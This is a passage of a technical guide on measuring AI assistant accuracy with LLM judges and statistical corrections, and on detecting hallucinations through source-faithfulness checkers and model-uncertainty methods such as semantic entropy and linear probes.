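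A tester who can collect 200 human labels might measure accuracy more precisely without the judge. If people marked a random 200 of this assistant's answers, the margin of error would be 4.2 points, less than half the margin with the judge. Finding 100 wrong answers from an assistant that is 90% accurate would take about 1,000 labels, which would be enough to measure its accuracy directly to within 2 points.

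According to Lee and colleagues' formula, the correction beats direct marking of a 90%-accurate system only if the judge is right at least about 93% of the time, assuming it recognises right and wrong answers equally well. For a system that is right half the time, 85% is enough. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The correction is therefore most useful when the labels already exist or when one audit set can serve many tests.

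### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is another way to combine a judge with human labels. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the audit set, then shifts the judge's score by that amount:

corrected accuracy = judge's pass rate on the test set − (judge's pass rate − human pass rate on the audit set).

Suppose people label a random 200 of the assistant's answers and pass 180 (90%), while the judge passes 168 (84%). The judge is 6 points too strict, so the tester adds 6 points to the judge's 84% pass rate on the other 1,000 answers and gets 90%. The tester doesn't need to estimate q1 and q0 separately.

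A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human figure and uses the judge only to adjust for an audit set that happened to be unusually easy or hard:

corrected accuracy = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test set − judge's pass rate on the audit set).

The tester chooses λ to make the margin as small as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human figure alone. In this example, λ is about 0.33. If the judge had passed 80% of the audit set but 84% of the test set, the audit answers would probably have been a little harder than average, and the method would add 1.3 points to the human figure.

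The methods give very different margins with the same 200 random labels and 1,000 judged answers.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.3 points |
| PPI | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.7 points |

PPI++ does best, but in a case study in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), adding a judge to 100 human-labelled conversations was only as informative as labelling 43 to 57 more. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which tested judges that rate how well AI does work tasks, found only a small gain.

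### Which correction to use

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that Rogan–Gladen has a larger variance than PPI in large random samples unless the judge is perfect. It also compares the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a random tenth of the votes as the audit set. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful. However, the judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and each audit set had fewer than 50 votes. The usual formula gives an interval about 25 points wide for that many votes alone, so even with PPI++ these judges seem to have added nothing.

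Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it can work even when the audit set and test set have different mixes of right and wrong answers. Suppose the audit set contains answers from an older version of the assistant that was right half the time. The judge passed 60% of those answers, so it was 10 points too lenient. PPI would subtract 10 points from the new version's 84% and report 74%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 90% if the judge passes right answers and fails wrong ones at the same rates as before.

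The two papers therefore disagree less than they appear. Chen and colleagues assume that the audit set is a random sample of the answers being measured, and they leave changes in the mix to future work. A tester who can label a fresh random sample in every round meets that assumption and should use PPI++. A tester who has to reuse old labels needs Rogan–Gladen and must assume that q1 and q0 have not changed. That assumption is doubtful if the new version writes longer or more confident answers, because length and confidence can sway the judge.

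### Comparing two models

Reusing one audit set is most appealing when comparing two models, because it halves the labelling. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. The judge saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured q1 and q0 on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models.

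The table gives the results with Mistral Large as the judge. Positive differences mean Gemma is more accurate, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's J on Gemma's answers | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Youden's J on Qwen's answers | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| True difference, in points | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
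| Rogan–Gladen, separate for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was nearly 5 points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The judge passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so Gemma was already 12.7 points behind in the raw scores. When two models share a correction, the difference between their corrected scores is the raw difference divided by J. Here J was 0.38, so the correction widened the gap to about 33 points and more than doubled the error.

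Separate corrections avoided this confident mistake, but Rogan–Gladen's interval was too wide to be useful because J was so low for Gemma 3. PPI++ got the order right but exaggerated the gap. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal. Although it belongs to the same family as Gemma 3, it passed a much smaller share of Gemma 3's right answers than of Qwen's, so a shared family doesn't reliably predict which way a judge will err.

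Fiedler recommends comparing J between models before sharing a correction. A clear difference, as in biology, is a reason not to share the correction. But in maths the difference in J could have been due to chance, and the shared correction still favoured Qwen when the models were almost equal. Labelling a random sample of each model's answers is safer, especially when the models are close.

The judges in this test had a hard task because they had no reference answer and graded the reasoning, while the true score depended only on the final choice. A judge that rejected a correct guess because of poor reasoning would therefore have been marked wrong. A judge with a good reference answer should do better, as the legal judge did with a J of 0.82. The tester still has to check whether the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

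### What to report

A score from a judge should come with enough detail for a reader to check or redo the correction:

- The judge's exact model version and full prompt, including whether it saw a reference answer or the context.
- The raw pass rate and the number of answers judged.
- The values of q1 and q0, with the counts behind them.
- The size of the audit set, which system its answers came from, how the tester chose them, and how well the human markers agreed.
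- The correction method, and an interval that includes the uncertainty from both the judged answers and the human labels.

The counts matter because q0 can be based on very few wrong answers. A random sample of 200 answers from a 90%-accurate assistant contains only about 20 wrong ones. If the judge marks 14 of them wrong, q0 is 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 85%. People should also label the audit answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, which might influence theirs. The corrected figure treats their labels as the truth, so any errors they share will remain in it. The same details are needed when a detector is tested against the judge's labels, because errors common to both can make the detector look more accurate than it is.

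Comparing models requires separate values of q1 and q0 for each model. For the single assistant in the worked example, a sufficient summary would name the judge, give its prompt, and state: "The judge passed 840 of 1,000 answers. In an audit set from the same assistant, the judge passed 90 of 100 right answers and failed 70 of 100 wrong ones. Corrected accuracy is 90%, with a 95% interval from 80% to almost 100%."

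## Flagging hallucinations by comparing the answer with its sources

A detector in everyday use has no reference answer, but in a RAG system it does have the context, so many detectors test faithfulness.

To compare these detectors, suppose the kettle shop has replaced its old help page, and another customer asks how to return a kettle bought online. The context now consists of two long help pages, which include these sentences:

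- Page 1: "You can return online orders within 30 days of delivery."
- Page 1: "Return postage costs £4.95."
- Page 1: "Small appliances must be unused."
- Page 2: "Kettles, toasters and irons are small appliances."

The assistant replies: "You have 30 days from delivery to return the kettle. The kettle must be unused. Return postage costs £4.59. You can exchange it for another model."

The context directly supports the 30-day limit. It also supports the rule that the kettle must be unused, but a detector has to combine pages 1 and 2 to confirm this. The postage price has two digits swapped. The offer of an exchange is true, but neither page mentions it. A perfect faithfulness detector would flag only the postage price and the exchange.

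### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Most training data for these models consists of pairs of single sentences, so they can do badly when the premise is a whole document. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model estimated a 0.91 probability that an article supported a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence.

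Their remedy was to cut both texts into sentences and score every pair. In the same example, this gives 12 scores.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

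The method keeps the highest score in each column, because one supporting sentence is enough, and then averages the three scores to get 0.67. The average is useful for ranking summaries, but it can be high even when one sentence is unsupported. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would pass this summary, so a live system should also check the lowest sentence score (0.04).

Another version of SummaC replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the scores in a column, which makes it less sensitive to a single extreme score. On six sets of news summaries, it had a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simpler version. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong answers that a detector flags and the share of right answers that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. Both versions can process more than 400 documents a minute on one graphics processor (GPU).

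The best size for the pieces of text depends on the entailment model. With a model trained on one standard dataset, the simpler version's balanced accuracy rose from 56% on whole texts to 70% on single sentences, and to 71% when the article was split into two-sentence blocks. With a model also trained on a second dataset, balanced accuracy was 72% on both whole texts and single sentences.

Splitting the context into sentences causes a false alarm in the kettle example. No single sentence on the help pages implies that the kettle must be unused, so every pair gets a low score. Two-sentence blocks would not help, because the two halves of the evidence are on different pages. The sentence with the wrong postage price should get a low score, but a weak model could miss the error because the rest of the sentence matches the source exactly.

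Some detectors use less compute by measuring how similar an answer is to its sources, rather than whether the sources entail it. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored answers by how closely their sentences resembled the retrieved passages. GPT-4's hallucinated answers scored higher on average than its sound ones. The test probably included only six or seven hallucinated GPT-4 answers, so the average is weak evidence, but one example shows how this can happen. An answer about cleaning under a laptop keyboard contained a hallucination but got the top score because its wording closely followed the passages. In Cherif's *HalluScan* (2026), entailment had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for the next best of six methods.

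### Small trained checkers

HHEM and MiniCheck build on entailment models, with extra training for checking longer texts. Each takes a source and a piece of text to check, and returns a score from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported).

HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, comes from Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. The first version could process only 512 tokens, source and answer together, and could miss unsupported details. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives the example of a summary that named the writers and, correctly, the director of the film *Boyhood*, although the source named neither. The first version scored the summary 0.98, while HHEM-2.1 scored it 0.26.

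Vectara reports that HHEM-2.1 takes 0.6 seconds to check an answer against a 4,096-token context on a consumer GPU. RAGAS, which splits the answer into claims, can take 35 seconds with GPT-4. The free version of HHEM catches far fewer hallucinations than the paid one, according to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*. Vectara tested both on summaries from RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 AI-written texts in which people marked the hallucinated words. The free HHEM-2.1-Open caught at most 38% of the hallucinated summaries in any group, while the paid HHEM-2.3 caught at least 76%. Vectara has an interest in that gap, but the result also reflects poorly on its own free model.

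MiniCheck's training data deals directly with evidence that a checker has to combine. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes how its developers made much of this data:

1. Take a claim written by a person and split it into single facts.
2. Have GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination.
3. Have GPT-4 write a document that includes all these sentences, and label the claim "supported".
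4. Write the document again without one of the sentences, check that the fact has lost its support, and label the claim "unsupported".

A model that only looks for a matching sentence will do badly on such data. The paper gives the example of a television discussion whose summary states that experts reject the airlines' excuse that weather and labour problems are beyond their control. In the transcript, the expert accepts the excuse for weather and rejects it only for labour. To catch the error, a checker has to test both parts of the sentence and read two speakers' remarks together.

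The best version of MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten human-labelled datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test items cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Splitting each sentence into single facts before checking it lowered MiniCheck's accuracy by 1.4 points and raised GPT-4's by only 0.3, while making the checks two to four times as expensive. Splitting a long answer into sentences is still worthwhile, because MiniCheck gives one score per text and does not mark where the error is.

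When there are several documents, MiniCheck checks the claim against each one separately and keeps the highest score. It would therefore still raise a false alarm about the unused kettle if it received the two help pages as separate documents. Joining the pages into one text should fix this, although the developers did not test MiniCheck on evidence spread across documents.

### Span taggers

A span tagger marks the doubtful words in an answer instead of scoring the whole text. LettuceDetect (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reads the context, the question and the answer together, and estimates the probability that each token in the answer is unsupported by the context. It then joins neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 into a span, which an application can highlight for the user.

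Kovács and Recski trained LettuceDetect on RAGTruth. One answer in that collection states that the third quartile splits off the "highest 75%" of the data, but the source has "lowest 75%". The human annotators marked only those two words. A tagger trained on many such examples should mark only "£4.59" in the kettle answer.

On RAGTruth's test data, the larger version had an F1 of 79% for deciding whether an answer contained any hallucination, and 59% for marking which characters were hallucinated. The first score was much higher for descriptions of businesses written from structured data (89%) than for answers to questions (70%) or news summaries (60%). The model can check 30 to 60 answers a second on one GPU, so a million answers would take about five to nine hours. The 2025 version reads at most 4,096 tokens and cannot use anything beyond that limit as evidence. Later versions support seven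 languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic.

The F1 of 79% is probably too high, because RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors. When other annotators re-marked 408 of its texts for a new test set, RAGTruth++, the number of hallucinated spans rose from 86 to 865. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested LettuceDetect on this set. About 92% of its flags were right, but it caught only 23% of the hallucinated answers. LettuceDetect was trained on the original labels, so it may have learned to accept the kinds of error that the annotators missed.

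### Prompted judges and FaithJudge

An AI judge can also check live answers against the context. It can read both help pages together and explain its verdict, but each check requires a call to a large model.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested several judges and prompts. With one prompt, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 85% on RAGTruth summaries but only 63% on FaithBench, which contains ten summaries of each of 75 articles. FaithBench's developers chose articles on which existing detectors, including GPT-4o with that prompt, often disagreed, so some of the drop comes from this selection.

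Tamber and colleagues then built FaithJudge, which shows the judge how people labelled other summaries of the same article. Each example includes the doubtful words, the relevant part of the source and a label for the type of problem. They tested it by giving the judge nine labelled summaries of an article and asking it to assess the tenth.

With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on FaithBench, compared with at best 69% for the same model without examples. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with a clear hallucination (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones (13%). These figures exclude summaries that people labelled as doubtful or as adding harmless background knowledge. FaithJudge was unreliable on those, and the human annotators often were too.

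FaithJudge's main drawback is that it needs human-labelled answers based on the same source. It therefore suits a benchmark that tests many models on fixed documents, but would be little use for an assistant that retrieves new web pages for every question. It would suit the kettle shop better, because customers ask about the same help pages repeatedly. If staff had labelled past answers about returns, those labels could show the judge that the unused rule applies to kettles and that £4.95 is the correct price.

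### Returning the evidence with the verdict

Someone reviewing a flag has to find the relevant passage, which can take longer than reading the answer. RT4CHART, a pipeline of prompts to a language model, returns that passage with each verdict. It works in five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims without looking at the context, so that the context cannot influence their wording.
2. Cut the context into overlapping chunks, by default 25 sentences long with 10 shared between neighbours.
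3. Compare each claim with each chunk and label it "entailed", "contradicted" or "not in context". One contradiction outweighs any support, and otherwise one supporting chunk is enough.
4. Check each claim again against the full context, using the chunk with the strongest signal as a hint, and quote the evidence for the final label.
5. Flag the answer if any claim is contradicted or not in the context.

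Checking a claim against the full context finds support that is scattered across chunks. Yu and colleagues give the example of a claim that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. The support is spread over three sentences and no chunk contains all of them, so checking each chunk separately always gives the label "not in context". The full check combines the sentences and changes the label to "entailed". It should do the same for the unused kettle, quoting one sentence from each help page.

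On RAGTruth++, RT4CHART caught 72% of the hallucinated answers, and 84.5% of its flags were right, for an F1 of 0.78. Without the full-context check, it caught 65.5%. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, it cost about one cent per answer. People still need to check the evidence it quotes. In a test on contradictions it had correctly found, its quotations only partly matched those people had chosen, with an F1 of 0.55. RT4CHART also tends to mark a whole sentence when only a few words are wrong.

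### What each detector would make of the kettle answer

The table gives the likely results for the kettle answer, judging from how each detector works. All of them should pass the 30-day limit.

| Detector | "Must be unused" (supported across two pages) | "£4.59" (altered number) | "Can exchange it" (not in the context) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment on sentence pairs | False alarm | Probably flags it | Flags it |
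| HHEM or MiniCheck | Passes it if both pages are in one text | Probably flags it | Flags it |
| LettuceDetect | May pass it, if both pages fit within the token limit | Marks the price | Marks the words |
| FaithJudge | Passes it if a labelled example covers the rule | Flags it, especially if an example gives the price | Flags it |
| RT4CHART | Passes it and quotes both pages | "Contradicted", with a quotation of £4.95 | "Not in context" |

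Altered numbers should be checked separately. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a sentence with one wrong name, date or number can still match its source closely overall. One of their signals is the number of values that the answer and the evidence share, divided by the number of different values in the two combined. For the postage sentence this is 0 out of 2, since £4.59 and £4.95 are different values. A simple program can calculate this with almost no computing power and add it to any of the other detectors.

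Comparing numbers does not help when the number is right but attached to the wrong thing. One source in RAGTruth reported an illness that affected 95 passengers and 5 crew, 100 people in total. A model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew", and the original annotators missed the error. Changes in certainty are also hard to catch. Yu and colleagues report that RT4CHART can accept a firm statement when the source was only tentative, because both are about the same subject.

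### Built-in checks from Microsoft and Vectara

Companies that host AI systems offer similar checks as a service. Microsoft calls its version groundedness detection, and Vectara offers HHEM as a "factual consistency score". Their documentation describes the following features and limits.

| | Microsoft | Vectara |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Answer, sources and, for question answering, the question | Answer, sources and language |
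| Output | Whether any text is ungrounded, and what percentage | Score from 0 to 1 |
| Languages | English | 11 with HHEM-2.3 |
| Explanation | Optional, but slower and requires the customer's own GPT-4o | The score carries no explanation |
| Correction | Can rewrite ungrounded text to match the source | Not part of the score |

Microsoft limited the answer and the question to 7,500 characters each, and its *Groundedness detection* gave a limit of 55,000 characters for the sources in 2024. *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, also from Microsoft, still listed the groundedness check as a preview in late 2025. Microsoft has optimised the check only for English, though customers can send text in other languages.

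A service may also not work as documented. In March 2025, J C, a user on Microsoft's support forum, reported that the check correctly flagged a text of 750 characters but returned "false", meaning no problem found, for one of 751. It returned an error only for texts above 7,500 characters. This was one user's experience with a preview version, but customers can easily test for the same fault by sending answers of different lengths that they know to be false. Without such a test, they could mistake a broken check for a run of good answers.

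Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation* describes its score as calibrated, so that a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance that the text is free of hallucinations, and suggests starting with a threshold of 0.5. When Yu and colleagues used that threshold on RAGTruth++, Vectara's check raised no false alarms but caught only 27% of the hallucinated answers. Customers should therefore test both the threshold and the claimed probabilities on their own answers. They should also record the model version, because Vectara's *Evaluate Factual Consistency* listed HHEM-2.2 as the default in late 2025, while the company's comparison of its paid and free models used HHEM-2.3.

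### What these checks cannot detect

All these detectors treat the context as true, so they would have passed the false claims from the shop's old help page. Microsoft tells customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date. Automatic correction can also introduce errors. In Microsoft's example, the service changes "SuperWidget v2.1" to "v2.2" to match the source. If v2.1 were correct and the source were wrong, the service would make a correct answer false.

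A detector also cannot check an answer against a document that the search never retrieved. Suppose the manufacturer has recalled the kettle and, according to a separate page, customers should send it back at any time, used or not. If the search missed that page, the detector would mark the 30-day limit and the rule that the kettle be unused as faithful, although both would be wrong for this customer. The only way to catch such errors is to test the search itself.

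A detector also cannot tell when an unsupported statement, such as the offer of an exchange, is true. A warning should therefore read something like "not found in the sources", unless a person or another check has established that the statement is wrong.

These detectors also miss important omissions, and automatically deleting the sentences they flag can create more. If an entailment model wrongly flagged the unused rule, deleting it would raise the answer's faithfulness score but remove the warning the customer most needed.

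## Flagging hallucinations from the model's own uncertainty

Many answers come with no documents to check them against, because the assistant did not search or the service does not show what it retrieved. A detector can then look for signs that the model was unsure. Some methods need only the text of the model's answers, others need the probabilities it assigned to its words, and still others need its internal activations. Most aim to test factuality rather than faithfulness.

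For example, suppose someone asks a model ten times what year the Bob Marley Museum opened, and it answers 1987 seven times, 1986 twice and 1985 once. The correct year is 1986.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to detect a hallucination is to prompt the model for a confidence score. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, shows the model its own answer, prompts it for a number between 0 and 1, and subtracts that number from 1 to get the risk of hallucination. A confidence of 0.9 therefore gives a risk of 0.1. If the program can't find a number in the reply, it assumes 0.5.

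A model's own uncertainty can flag its hallucinations only if the model gives lower confidence scores to its wrong answers. Small models often don't. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Larger models vary in how closely their stated confidence matches whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It graded them by Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.09 at 30%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and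 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367.

Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. That does not prove their confidence was badly calibrated, because a model that was right 70% of the time and always stated 70% would be perfectly calibrated yet score 0.21. Flash-Lite's result is stronger evidence of poor calibration, because it would have scored better, at 0.25, by stating 50% every time.

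The model that always states 70% would also be useless for detecting hallucinations, since it gives right and wrong answers the same risk. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, but even the model whose confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones was only 12.4 points more confident when it was right.

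The same confidence level can also correspond to different accuracy in different models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% of the answers right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84%. Overconfidence also varies with the kind of question. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined judges' confidence in their own verdicts. Among one group of judges, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, while the choice of judge explained 15%. A confidence threshold that works for one model and task may therefore fail for another.

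An alternative is to ask the model a yes-or-no question. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) asked two Llama models whether a particular sentence in their previous reply contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81–0.89 for short trivia answers but only 0.58–0.68 for sentences in long answers. Training the models on this task helped only slightly.

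### Asking again and comparing the answers

If a model has learned a fact well, it should give the same answer each time, while invented details are more likely to change. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) turned this idea into a detector that needs neither a database nor access to the model's internals. *SAC3* (2023) describes the usual steps:

1. Generate the answer at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random the text is.
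2. Ask the same question several more times at a higher temperature.
3. Measure how far the new answers disagree with the first, from 0 (they agree) to 1 (they disagree).

In the museum example, if the first answer was 1987, three of the ten later answers above would disagree with it, giving a simple score of 0.3. A longer answer needs a score for each sentence. If every version of a biography gives the same nationality but a different date of birth, only the sentence with the date should get a high score.

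SelfCheckGPT has five ways to compare answers, including an entailment model and a prompt to a language model. Another compares short runs of words, so it can treat a reworded answer as a factual disagreement. Versions also differ in whether a high score means agreement or disagreement. In the version that *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) tested, a high score means that the answers agree, so a threshold from the opposite convention would flag the wrong answers.

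The main drawback is having to generate extra responses. In tests reported in *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026), SelfCheckGPT with ten samples took about 28.5 seconds per answer, compared with about 5.3 seconds for one verdict from a GPT-4o judge.

### Perplexity and semantic entropy

A model produces text by giving a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. Perplexity measures how unlikely the chosen tokens were. It is 1/p for one token with probability p and, for a longer answer, the exponential of the average −ln p over its tokens.

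Suppose the model gives "1987" a probability of 0.7, "1986" 0.2 and "1985" 0.1, and treats each year as one token. The perplexities are 1.4, 5 and 10, so "1987", the most common wrong answer, looks safer than the right one. Perplexity can also be high for harmless reasons, such as when the model has to divide its probability between "It opened in 1986" and "The museum opened its doors in 1986", which mean the same thing.

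Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. Obeso and colleagues, who credit the method to work published in 2023 and 2024, calculated it as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. For each pair, ask a language model whether each answer implies the other. If both do, link them.
3. Put all linked answers in one group.
4. Find the share p of the answers in each group, and compute H = −Σ p ln p over the groups.

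The museum answers form groups of 7, 2 and 1, so

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

Entropy is given in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, not how much support the leading answer has. Two groups of five give 0.69 nats, less than the museum example, even though the leading answer has fewer votes than it did there.

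Some versions weight each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. The version above only counts answers, so a user can run it without access to those probabilities.

This method does worse on long answers than on trivia. To apply it to long answers, Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each name or date, sampled ten continuations and grouped them. But a sentence that begins "The museum opened in" could continue with "1986" or "Kingston". Both are true, yet they would fall into separate groups and raise the entropy, which may partly explain the worse results.

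### When the model repeats the same mistake

If all ten answers were 1987, they would form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy would be −1 × ln 1 = 0. The method would therefore assign the lowest possible risk to a false answer that the model gives every time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the model's original wrong answer. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36–0.54, which is no better than guessing, compared with 0.82–0.92 on other errors. A poor result was almost inevitable, since the definition selects errors on which all the samples agree. More worryingly, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so. Sampling could therefore miss a growing share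 of errors as models get larger.

A second model can help flag errors that the first model makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But models that learned the same popular misconception would still agree with each other.

### Linear probes

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Anyone with the model's weights can record these numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses them to estimate whether the text is wrong. For token i, Obeso and colleagues compute

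pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here hᵢ is the hidden state from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and w and b are weights that the probe learns from labelled examples. The function σ turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes 0.88). The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens. The calculation takes almost no time, so the probe can flag a name as soon as the model writes it.

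Most of the work is in the labels. Obeso and colleagues produced them in four steps:

1. Models wrote long answers to questions about specialist topics, famous people, research and landmark court cases.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities (people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations) and searched the web for each one.
3. It labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.
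4. A program discarded any entity that did not appear word for word in the answer, because Claude occasionally labelled text that was not there.

The main probes were trained on about 25,000 answers, including some to trivia questions. A labelled phrase is often longer than the error in it. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong. Training therefore started with every token and gradually shifted to the highest-scoring token in each phrase.

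A second version trains the probe together with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights inside the model. The table gives the AUROC on answers from Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

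The mathematics result is notable because the probes were not trained on mathematics, and a calculation can be wrong without containing an invented name. The trivia figures probably overstate performance, since the test kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

The probe with adapters caught 72% of the hallucinated entities in long factual answers, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use. On SimpleQA, they also made Llama-3.3-70B abstain whenever a token's score passed 0.5. Its wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 per 100 questions, but its right answers also fell, from 21 to 10.

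Adapters also change what the model writes. With adapters alone, Llama-3.1-8B won only 36% of comparisons with its original version, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 71% to 63%. Penalizing departures from the original model's probabilities fixed both problems and lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

All these results depend on Claude's labels. A person checked 50 of them and agreed with 84%, but with so few items the true rate could be from 71% to 92%. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling process found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

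Those false alarms matter because most entities are usually correct. If 200 of 1,000 entities were false, the process would, at these rates, label 161 of the false ones and 126 of the true ones as hallucinated, so 44% of its "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. These wrong labels could lower a probe's measured AUROC, because some of its correct verdicts would count as mistakes, or raise it if the probe learned to make the same mistakes as Claude.

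### Checking a closed model with an open one

Outsiders cannot attach a probe to closed models such as ChatGPT, whose weights are not public, but they can give the finished answer to a separate open model and read that model's hidden states.

Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models. A probe's AUROC on another model's answers was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. All the probes did worse on answers from larger models, perhaps because the smaller models had not learned some of the correct facts in those answers. This is a reason for caution when using a small open model to check a leading closed one.

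Tan and colleagues found that probing a second model could also detect self-consistent errors. On science questions, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states detected that model's self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.83. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B, which processed the same answers, reached 0.87 without using Qwen's hidden states. Neither probe needed a source document.

Two 2026 methods do need the source, so they test faithfulness. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave an open model the context, question and answer, then averaged its hidden states over the answer. A linear probe on that average had an AUROC of 0.88–0.89 on RAGTruth across four open models. When the researchers asked the same models whether any part of the answer lacked support, the AUROC was 0.42–0.73, although they tried only one prompt. The smallest model took 60 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre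 GPU.

The probe did worse on the closed models tested, with an AUROC of 0.81 for GPT-4. Its F1 at the default threshold was about 0.40 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers. All the answers came from 2023 models, and RAGTruth's original labels missed many errors.

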